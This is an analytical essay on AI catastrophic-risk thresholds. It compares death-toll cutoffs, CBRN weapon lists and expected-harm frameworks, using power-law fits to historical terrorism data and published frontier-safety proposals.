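Anterola and colleagues criticise the companies for setting thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. They also show that thresholds with similar wording can depend on different things. OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, whereas DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm is expected from the model. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching DeepMind's.

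### The thresholds on the historical curve

The number of attacks above each line follows from the fit that Clauset and Woodard published for the RAND-MIPT database, with α at 2.4 and 994 attacks that killed at least 10 people in forty years. The expected number that kill at least u people is

N(u) = 994 × (u / 10)^−1.4

The next table applies this formula to the thresholds in the laws and frameworks, and to two much larger death tolls. The expected counts and shares in the table and the rest of this section are calculated from the published fit and do not appear in Clauset and Woodard's paper.

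| Deaths | Expected attacks in 40 years | Recorded attacks | Share of attacks with at least 10 deaths | Share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 | 104 | 103 | 10.5% | 53% |
| At least 100 | 40 | 34 | 4.0% | 40% |
| At least 1,000 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.16% | 16% |
| At least 10,000 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.006% | 6% |
| At least 1 million | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.00001% | 1% |

The recorded counts for 50 and 100 deaths are the 102 and 33 attacks used in Reich and Porter's fits, plus the New York attack, which they left out. They counted attacks with more than 50 or 100 deaths rather than at least that many, but this makes little difference. The state laws also use "more than 50" as their threshold, for which the formula gives 102 attacks.

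The agreement at 50 deaths is close, but the fit used these same attacks, so it isn't an independent test. At 100 deaths, the gap between 40 and 34 is well within what chance could produce. At 1,000, the fit predicts 1.6 attacks and the record contains only one, in New York. If the fit is right, the chance of seeing one or none is slightly better than even.

There seem to be slightly fewer attacks than expected between the last two lines. The fit predicts about four attacks with at least 500 deaths, but only New York and perhaps the Sinjar bombing, with about 500, reached that size. The chance of two or fewer is about 22 per cent, so this shortfall too could easily be luck. Clauset and Woodard advise against treating slight bends in the upper tail as evidence for or against any of their three curves.

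"Thousands of people" is a less precise threshold than 50. If it means at least 2,000 deaths, the fit predicts 0.6 such attacks in forty years. If it means at least 3,000, the fit predicts 0.3, and the New York attack falls just below the threshold.

These counts also do not show how many past attacks would have met the legal definitions if an AI model had helped with them. Most of the 103 attacks with more than 50 deaths involved conventional weapons, and the state laws would exclude those unless the model had acted unsupervised or escaped control. When casualties are fitted separately for each weapon type, chemical and biological attacks make up only about 1 per cent of the expected attacks with at least 100 casualties. The laws' list of causes therefore excludes far more past attacks than their numerical threshold does.

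### Injuries and incidents

The laws count serious injuries as well as deaths, so the curve for deaths understates how many attacks would meet their thresholds. Adding up the casualty fits for the six weapon types gives about 450 attacks with at least 50 casualties between 1968 and mid-2006, more than four times the number with at least 50 deaths. But those fits count every recorded injury, however minor, so the number of attacks that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people is probably between about 100 and 450. Databases that don't record how serious injuries were can't narrow that range.

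Whether a chemical attack crosses a threshold can depend on which injuries are counted. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 12 people and severely injured 54, according to Byers. The total of 66 is above the state laws' threshold of 50, but the deaths alone fall far short of it. Counting everyone who sought help would bring the total to more than 5,000, which meets the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition only if the word "grave" is ignored.

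The Oregon salmonella attack made 751 people ill but killed nobody. It would exceed the legal threshold only if more than 50 of those illnesses were serious injuries, a term that the definitions sections of the three laws don't define.

They don't define a "single incident" either, so coordinated attacks raise the same problem for courts as for databases. If someone used an AI model to make a poison and released it in four cities, killing 20 people in each, a court could count this as one incident with 80 deaths or as four incidents, each below the threshold.

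The laws also require a "foreseeable and material" risk but don't specify how probable the harm must be. In a fat-tailed distribution, the size of an attack is hard to separate from its probability. On the fitted curve, an attack that kills at least ten people has roughly a 1 in 10 chance of killing at least 50, and a 1 in 630 chance of killing at least 1,000. A developer could reasonably call the 1 in 10 chance material but disagree with a regulator about whether the 1 in 630 chance is.

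### How much of the harm is above each line?

The last column of the earlier table shows what share of expected deaths comes from attacks above each threshold. It counts only attacks with at least ten deaths, because the power law doesn't describe smaller ones.

Deriving it takes two steps. If we keep only the attacks above a threshold u, they still follow a power law with the same α, but the curve now starts at u. The average toll of those attacks is therefore

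average above u = u × (α − 1) / (α − 2)

At α = 2.4, this is 3.5 × u. Multiplying the share of attacks above the line by their average toll, and dividing by the average for the whole tail, gives

share of deaths above u = (u / x_min)^−(α − 2)

For u = 1,000 and x_min = 10, the share is 100^−0.4, or 16 per cent. So a threshold of 1,000 deaths excludes more than 99.8 per cent of the attacks in the tail and 84 per cent of the expected deaths.

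These are long-run averages, and any one record can differ widely from them. A forty-year record has about a 21 per cent chance of containing no attack with 1,000 or more deaths, which would make the observed share above that threshold zero. In the RAND-MIPT record to June 2006, the New York attack accounts for about 7 per cent of all deaths, including those in small attacks.

The shares also depend heavily on the shape of the tail. Clauset and Woodard give α a standard error of 0.1, so the next table shows the results for α two standard errors below and above the estimate. The last column uses the log-normal curve from the previous section, extended to a million deaths.

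| Deaths | α = 2.2 | α = 2.4 | α = 2.6 | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 | 72% | 53% | 38% | 46% |
| At least 100 | 63% | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| At least 1,000 | 40% | 16% | 6% | 5% |
| At least 10,000 | 25% | 6% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| At least 1 million | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0005% |

At the state laws' threshold of 50 deaths, the highest estimate is less than twice the lowest, so it's fairly safe to say that attacks above it cause around half of the expected deaths in the tail. For attacks above 1,000 deaths, the estimates range from 5 to 40 per cent, and nobody can say with similar confidence whether these attacks cause a small or a large share. The estimates for attacks above a million deaths are too uncertain to be useful.

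The GTD gives an even lower share. Its best fit starts at 39 deaths and has an α of 2.91. Under this fit, attacks with at least 1,000 deaths would account for 5 per cent of the expected deaths from attacks with at least 39. If α were 2.4 instead, they would account for 27 per cent.

### When α is 2 or below

The formula for the share of deaths works only when the average toll is finite. When α is 2 or less, the share depends on where the ceiling is.

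Dividing attacks into tenfold bands (10 to 100 deaths, 100 to 1,000, and so on) shows why. At α = 2.4, each band contributes about 40 per cent as many expected deaths as the one before, so the highest bands add little. At α = 2, every band contributes the same number. If the ceiling is 10,000 deaths, one of the three bands above 10 deaths is above 1,000, so attacks above 1,000 account for a third of the expected deaths. With a ceiling of a million, they account for three-fifths. Below α = 2, the highest band contributes the most.

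The following table gives the share of the expected toll that comes from attacks with tolls above 1,000. The α = 1.93 column uses Clauset and Woodard's estimate for international terrorism. The α = 1.5 column uses the exponent for chemical and biological attacks. That exponent describes casualties, so the thresholds and ceilings in its column are also in casualties.

| Ceiling | α = 2.4 | α = 2.0 | α = 1.93 | α = 1.5 |
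|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 33% | 39% | 71% |
| 1 million | 15% | 60% | 69% | 97% |
| 8 billion | 16% | 78% | 88% | over 99.9% |

If the exponent of 1.5 held for attacks of all sizes, a threshold of 1,000 casualties would exclude nearly all chemical and biological attacks but very little of the expected harm from them. For terrorism in general, the same threshold would exclude most of the attacks and most of the expected harm. The effect of a single threshold therefore depends on the type of weapon. But the exponent comes from only 19 attacks, so these results illustrate how much the tail matters and are not estimates of real risk.

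### Why the curve gives no natural threshold

Some distributions do suggest where to draw a line. Suppose that attack sizes above 10 deaths followed an exponential curve with the same average as the power law, 35 deaths. Attacks above 50 deaths would then average 75. Practically no attacks would reach 1,000 deaths, and those above 1,000 would average 1,025. Since almost no attack would be much larger than the line, a regulator could set it just beyond the usual range and treat everything above it as exceptional.

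Under a power law with α at 2.4, attacks above any threshold kill an average of 3.5 times the threshold number. The average is therefore 175 deaths for attacks above 50, 350 for attacks above 100, and 3,500 for attacks above 1,000. Half of the attacks above any threshold kill fewer than 1.64 times the threshold number, which is 82 people for a threshold of 50. Only about 1 in 66 of the attacks above 50 deaths reaches 1,000, but these account for 30 per cent of the expected deaths from all attacks above 50.

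Moving the threshold therefore changes how much a law covers by a predictable amount, without crossing a boundary between kinds of attack. When California and New York lowered their thresholds from 100 to 50, the expected number of attacks above the threshold rose 2.6-fold, from 40 to 104, and the share of expected deaths rose from 40 to 53 per cent. Lowering it from 50 to 25 would multiply the expected number of attacks by 2.6 again and raise the share of expected deaths to 69 per cent.

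Mohler found modest evidence of a break at 80 deaths for attacks with explosives, between the old and new legal thresholds. That is the closest thing to a break in the data. A log-normal distribution has no break either. Under the log-normal in the table above, the average toll of attacks above the threshold falls gradually from about 2.6 times the threshold at 50 deaths to 2.0 times at 1,000 and 1.8 times at 10,000.

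A lawmaker can still have good reasons for choosing a particular threshold that don't depend on the fitted curve, such as how many seriously injured people hospitals can treat at once or how many incidents a regulator has the staff to investigate. The curve can be used to estimate how many attacks and deaths a threshold would exclude, but these estimates are reasonably accurate at 50 deaths and very inaccurate at thousands.

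## Should AI hazard categories be drawn by weapon or by death toll?

A death toll measures what people most want to prevent, but nobody can observe it before an attack happens. A weapon type gives evaluators something to test, but a list of CBRN weapons leaves out the methods used in the deadliest terrorist attacks so far. Several laws and proposals therefore combine the two. A law that requires both a listed weapon and a high toll covers less than either condition would alone. A developer that estimates harm before deciding which abilities to test for can cover more, but only if the estimates are good enough.

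### An older version of the dispute

American officials had much the same disagreement over "weapons of mass destruction", a term that describes a level of harm but usually refers to a list of weapons. *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"* (Carus, 2012) identified more than 40 definitions with some official standing, most of them variations on five. Even the Department of Defense had adopted inconsistent definitions.

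The Simons Center's *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem* compares two definitions of WMD. The first covers biological and radiological weapons and any "destructive device", such as a bomb, grenade, rocket or mine, so a grenade qualifies however few people it kills. The second, from the Department of Defense's dictionary, covers only chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that can cause mass casualties or a high order of destruction. The Sinjar truck bombing, which killed about 500 people, meets the first definition but not the second.

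AI policy has mostly adopted the narrower list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN). Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats CBRN as one class and notes that some people add explosives (CBRNE).

### The case for death tolls

Under the power law that Clauset and Woodard fitted to terrorist attacks, those that kill at least 50 people make up about a tenth of attacks in the tail but account for about half of the expected deaths. A threshold of 50 deaths therefore covers much of the harm while ignoring most attacks. This is an inference from their fit, not an argument they make.

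The same curve has no natural break, so regulators can't use it to decide where to put the threshold. As a result, thresholds for "catastrophic" differ by a factor of at least 200,000. The state laws use more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths as an example. Chin's example is several million, and *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) reserves the word for threats that could kill at least tens of millions.

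Regulators in other industries often set a limit that covers events of all sizes instead of a single number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the F/N diagram, which plots F, the yearly frequency of events that kill at least N people, against N. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line, and the regulator's limit can also be drawn as one.

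Suppose a regulator limits the frequency of attacks that kill at least a given number of people, and the limit falls tenfold with each tenfold rise in deaths. For a hazard with a tail exponent (α) of 2.4, the frequency falls 25-fold with each such rise, so a hazard within the limit at 10 deaths stays within it at every larger size. With α at 1.5, the frequency falls only about threefold, so a hazard that starts at a tenth of the limit at 10 deaths reaches the limit at 1,000 and exceeds it above that. The regulator still has to choose how steeply the limit falls, which depends on how much worse it judges one large attack to be than many small ones.

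It would be almost impossible to check whether an AI model meets the limits that other industries use. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an event with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. The RAND-MIPT fit implies about one terrorist attack of that size every 25 years. An AI model that made all attacks 1 per cent more common would therefore add about 400 times the frequency that the most lenient limit allows. To meet that limit, the model would have to increase attacks by less than 0.003 per cent, and no uplift trial could detect so small a change. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because some of these limits apply to particular installations or activities, while people use a frontier model all over the world.

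Another argument for drawing categories by death toll is that looking only at CBRN weapons would have missed the deadliest attacks in both major databases. The attacks on New York in 2001, Sinjar in 2007 and southern Israel in 2023, and the massacre of 1,180 refugees in Rwanda in 1994, all used other means.

One objection is that these attackers didn't need AI. Koessler and colleagues argue that where a risk already exists, a threshold should usually apply to the increase that AI causes, not to the total. They add that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks. Bombings are common enough that even a small percentage rise could mean many more deaths.

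According to the casualty fits for each weapon type, doubling the number of chemical and biological attacks would add as many attacks with at least 100 casualties as a 1.4 per cent rise in bombings. The equivalent rise in bombings is 14 per cent for attacks with at least 1,000 casualties and about 150 per cent for those with at least 10,000. Leaving explosives off the list of AI hazard categories is therefore reasonable if AI barely helps bombers, or if only the largest attacks matter. The trial by Hong and colleagues and Anthropic's trials tested help with biology, so they don't measure how much AI helps bombers.

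Weapon type is also a poor guide to the toll of any one attack. Most explosive attacks in RAND-MIPT had fewer than 49 casualties, while the Nairobi bombing had more than 5,000.

Before a model's release, evaluators can test what it is able to do, but they can't observe a death toll. Koessler and colleagues point out that harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. Before an attack, people can only estimate how many it could kill, and that number depends heavily on the weapon. A death-toll threshold that developers apply in advance is therefore partly a list of weapons.

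Koessler and colleagues also argue for measuring harm directly, but for a reason that doesn't depend on the shape of the tail. If regulators express every risk in expected deaths or dollars, they can set the same limit for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. Thresholds that developers set separately for each capability may tolerate far more harm in one area than in another. Koessler and colleagues concede that consistent estimates would bring the same benefit even without a formal threshold.

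Deaths are also only one kind of harm. A threshold based on deaths would leave out large-scale discrimination and the decline of democratic norms. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) criticises capability categories for the same omissions.

### The case for weapon types

Weapons differ in the tails of their death-toll distributions and in the maximum number of people they can kill. The weapon with the fattest tail eventually accounts for most of the extreme risk, so a regulator concerned with the largest attacks should focus on that weapon, even if attackers rarely use it. Clauset and colleagues published the tail exponents, but using them to draw AI hazard categories is an inference.

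The evidence for this inference is weak for contagious agents, where it matters most because they could kill far more people than chemical weapons. The exponent of 1.5 for chemical and biological weapons comes from 19 attacks, almost all of them probably chemical. The record of natural epidemics is better evidence that contagious agents have a fat tail. That record supports a separate category for contagious pathogens, but the case for treating chemical weapons as equally dangerous depends almost entirely on the 19 attacks.

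This is also a reason to split CBRN into smaller categories. Chin argues that dimensions such as intent, reach and the degree of human involvement describe AI risks better than fixed categories do. But he gives all CBRN risks one profile, in which the harm stays mainly with those directly involved, and this describes an epidemic poorly. None of his seven dimensions measures the number of deaths, so the profile doesn't distinguish a nerve agent from a pandemic virus.

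A stronger argument for drawing categories by weapon is that the steps AI helps attackers with differ from weapon to weapon. Anterola and colleagues make this case in detail for biology. Planning an attack mostly requires information, but obtaining materials means overcoming physical obstacles and supplier screening, and preparing an agent for use takes practical skill that people rarely learn from text. General-purpose language models mainly lower the informational barriers, while specialised biological design tools affect the design of the agent itself.

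Safeguards are also specific to particular weapons. Screening orders for synthetic DNA doesn't stop a truck bomb or a cyberattack. If a developer knows only that its model must not help kill 50 people, it doesn't know which questions the model should refuse or which experts to hire as testers.

Koessler and colleagues consider a split by weapon optional but give three practical reasons for it. Regulators could start by setting numerical limits for the types of attack with better data. Developers already test by domain, and different government departments hold the intelligence on different weapons.

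If a hazard category is split, each part needs a stricter limit than the whole to keep the total risk the same. American rules for space launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of the three. A developer that divided misuse into ten weapon types and kept the original limit for each would permit ten times as much risk in total.

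Some of the help that AI gives isn't specific to any weapon. An AI agent that can plan and carry out long tasks could assist a bomber or a hacker as easily as a poisoner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 participants, argues that AI risk doesn't sit within any one domain. It uses the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

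Weapon types belong mainly to the first factor and death tolls to the third. Neither covers vulnerability, such as a hospital with no backup for its computer systems.

A fixed list also discourages people from looking for new risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks, and their frameworks concentrated on predefined categories such as CBRN and cyberattacks. This is a serious weakness given the historical record. Clauset and Woodard estimated that explosives were far more likely than chemical or biological weapons to produce an attack on the scale of 11 September, but the actual attackers used hijacked planes.

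### Using estimated harm to set capability tests

The expert survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* separated a risk's domain from its severity. The experts gave substantial probability to both catastrophic and less severe outcomes. Under this approach, a category such as weapons and cyberattacks can include both minor and catastrophic harms, and nobody has to decide in advance how severe the harm will be.

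Koessler and colleagues turn this separation into a procedure. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. For example, a regulator might say that a new model must not raise the yearly chance of an attack with 1,000 deaths by more than a stated amount. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as giving a novice working instructions for a known biological agent. They recommend three steps:

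1. Define risk thresholds.
2. Build models of how a capability could lead to harm, and use them to help set capability thresholds.
3. Rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

They also propose using the computing power that went into training a model as an initial filter to identify which models need closer scrutiny.

They argue for starting from risk because companies have an incentive to decide, after seeing the results, that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a limit set in advance makes that harder. They add that a limit on harm leaves companies free to find better safeguards, so regulators don't lock in today's methods.

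Koessler and colleagues' main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. Raman and colleagues likewise warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may span a very broad range instead of giving a clear line. Companies could also exploit the uncertainty to produce conveniently low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall estimate. For now, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

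An example shows how much the estimates matter. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose also that one group a year attempts a biological attack, and that every successful attack kills at least 10 people. The group must pass six stages to succeed. Without AI, it has a 50 per cent chance at each stage, so 1.6 per cent of attempts succeed.

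If α for biological attacks is 1.5, a tenth of successful attacks kill at least 1,000 people, so the model can raise the success rate by only 0.1 percentage points before it reaches the limit. Raising the chance of passing one stage from 50 to just over 53 per cent would do that. If α is 2.4, only about 1 in 630 successful attacks kills that many, and even a model that made passing one stage certain would stay within the limit. The right capability threshold therefore depends on α, which nobody has been able to estimate.

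Companies have adopted capability thresholds without first defining how much risk they will accept. Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that was. Stelling and colleagues found little change a year later. All twelve companies in their study scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

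### A common threshold based on expected harm

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to apply this approach to all the leading companies at once. They wanted a common minimum that outsiders could check, and they measured misuse by expected annual harm.

For cyberattacks, they propose stronger safeguards for any AI model that ever completes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. No model released before 2026 had done so. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The expected-harm calculation shows why the threshold matters, but Anterola and colleagues write that the threshold would stand even if their estimates of financial damage changed, because it marks the point at which models go from never completing an attack to sometimes completing one.

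A single success is enough to cross the proposed threshold, which requires the lower end of a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval to be above zero. The requirement is meant to stop one lucky run from deciding the result, but the lower end of this type of interval is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. The chance of crossing the threshold also depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 5 per cent success rate has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 92 per cent chance in 50. The proposal also fixes the number of attempts in advance, which helps to make models comparable but doesn't remove the role of luck.

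They compare two companies to show the effect of omitting a category from a list. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" for cyberattacks, restricted access and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but the company's scaling policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the policy required no response.

Expected harm has an advantage over weapon type or death toll alone because it depends on who can use the model. The same model could be acceptable for internal use but too dangerous for public release. To reduce the estimated extra cyber harm from $68 billion to $1 billion a year, access controls would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access. This figure is meant as a target for auditors, since nobody has shown that any existing controls achieve it.

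Adding up annual harm also brings in attacks that are individually small. About 73 per cent of the estimated cyber damage comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, and a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in a single incident would miss nearly all of this damage. A company trying to prevent catastrophes could therefore need a different threshold for the same model than one trying to prevent the most harm on average.

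For biology, Anterola and colleagues set no threshold that companies could use now. They describe one that would be met if simulations showed AI raising the chance of a successful attack by a preset factor, such as two, mostly by helping attackers obtain materials, prepare the agent and deliver it. Better planning alone wouldn't count, because models already do well on planning tests and the later stages would still stop most attackers. Nobody has yet produced the estimates for those later stages.

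They also acknowledge that their biological threshold targets mass-casualty attacks, while California's law applies at just over 50 deaths. Their threshold would therefore miss many attacks that the law covers, and they describe it as a complement to the law.

### Why expected harm needs caution

When the tail is fat enough, expected harm depends mostly on events nobody has observed. Phillips-Robins explains this problem using the economist Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem. Economists usually assume that people dislike risk and that losing a dollar hurts more when they have fewer dollars left. If the distribution of possible losses also has a fat enough tail, the expected loss becomes infinite, and society should spend nearly everything to prevent a catastrophe.

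Real losses can't be infinite, because human extinction sets an upper limit. But the answer depends heavily on the maximum loss analysts assume. The same problem arises for attacks with α at 1.5, where a regulator could raise the estimated harm tenfold by assuming a maximum 100 times higher.

Very small probabilities can also decide how hazards rank. The RAND-MIPT fit implies about 870 expected deaths a year from terrorist attacks that kill at least ten people. An engineered pandemic that killed all 8 billion people would match that average at a yearly probability of about 1 in 9 million. The lowest extinction risk that Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculated or collected implies about a seventh as many expected deaths as these attacks, and the highest implies about 1,800 times as many. Expected deaths can't settle which hazard deserves more attention when the inputs are this uncertain.

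Phillips-Robins suggests giving less weight to an estimate the less certain it is, by combining it with what is normal for similar policies. Suppose the effects of past policies were spread around zero in a normal curve with a standard deviation of 100 lives, and suppose the error in any new estimate is as large as the estimate itself. A claim that a policy saves x lives then shrinks to

x × 100² / (100² + x²)

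The method reduces a claim of 100 lives to an expected value of 50, but a claim of 1,000 to about 10, so the larger claim ends up with the lower expected value. This is a useful defence against wild claims, but it depends on a normal curve, under which enormous effects are practically impossible. Deaths in attacks, wars and epidemics don't follow such a curve, so the method could also dismiss a real danger.

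He still prefers rough numbers to the precautionary principle, which tells policymakers to act against extreme threats even when they can't calculate the probability. AI might help cure diseases or cause them, so both banning and allowing a technology can carry a risk of catastrophe. Anyone who chooses between them is making assumptions about the probabilities, even if they don't write any down. He advises government agencies to calculate costs and benefits first, then give a separate written argument whenever the result depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

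Anterola and colleagues refuse to put a number on biological risk, which seems to conflict with this advice. They object that nobody could check such a number against real attacks. But a developer that releases a model without a biological threshold has still accepted some level of risk. A wide range would at least make that decision visible, even if it were too uncertain to use as a rule for releasing models. Raman and colleagues recommend handling this kind of uncertainty by setting thresholds with a margin of safety.

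### Five test cases

The table shows how each scheme would apply to four kinds of real or possible attack, and to the 11 September attacks, which few lists would have included beforehand, if an AI model had given the attackers important help. The first three schemes are based on the attack's actual result, and the last on an assessment of the model before release.

| Case | More than 50 deaths | CBRN and cyber list | Listed weapon and more than 50 deaths | Estimated harm sets the tests |
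|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | misses | catches | misses | depends on the chance of a deadlier release |
| Sinjar truck bombs, 2007 | catches | misses | misses | catches only if AI helps bombers enough |
| 11 September 2001 | catches | misses | misses | catches only if someone foresees the method |
| Contagious pathogen | catches only if it spreads | catches | catches only if it spreads | catches if the estimate includes large outbreaks |
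| Cyberattack that disables hospitals | depends on how investigators count deaths | catches | depends on how investigators count deaths | catches if the tests cover cyberattacks |

A scheme that requires both a listed weapon and more than 50 deaths wouldn't definitely cover any of the five. The state laws have roughly this form but are broader. They count serious injuries, which would put the Tokyo attack above the threshold by Byers's figures. They also cover foreseeable risks, so a developer would have to consider how many people a sarin attack could kill, not only how many died in Tokyo.

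Judged by past averages, chemical attacks like the one in Tokyo would be a low priority. Chemical attacks in the Global Terrorism Database killed about 19 people a year worldwide, so doubling them would add no more expected deaths than a 2 per cent rise in all terrorist attacks that kill at least ten people. The case for testing AI models on nerve agents depends on the possibility of a much deadlier release. The Tokyo attack killed 12 or 13 people, which neither confirms nor rules out that possibility.

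A threshold of 50 deaths would include the Sinjar truck bombings, but a threshold of 1,000 would not. A CBRN list would exclude them however many people they killed. Adding explosives to the list would include them, but also thousands of bombings that killed few people or nobody, and developers would have to test for knowledge that is useful in mining and demolition.

A death-toll threshold is the only scheme in the table that clearly covers the 11 September attacks. It doesn't require anyone to name the weapon in advance, which helps a court or an investigator after an attack but gives a developer almost nothing to test beforehand. Koessler and colleagues accept that a complete model of how AI could cause harm is extremely difficult to build, and suggest starting with a few important scenarios. An analyst who did so in 2000 could easily have left out hijacked airliners.

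A weapon list works best for a contagious pathogen. The same release could infect nobody or start a pandemic, so its actual death toll is a poor measure of how dangerous it was to help the attackers. None of the 31 biological attacks in the GTD would cross a threshold of 50 deaths. A risk threshold could also miss the danger if it covers too short a period. Koessler and colleagues consider twelve months a convenient period for companies but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years.

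Suppose a cyberattack disrupts hospitals treating 10,000 emergency patients, and their death rate rises from 2 to 2.6 per cent. That is 60 extra deaths, enough to cross a threshold of 50, but no doctor could say which of the 260 patients who died would otherwise have lived. Investigators who counted only deaths they could trace directly to the attack might find none. Even if a court accepted the figure of 60, the state laws' definition would not cover an attack in which criminals had directed the AI model at every step.
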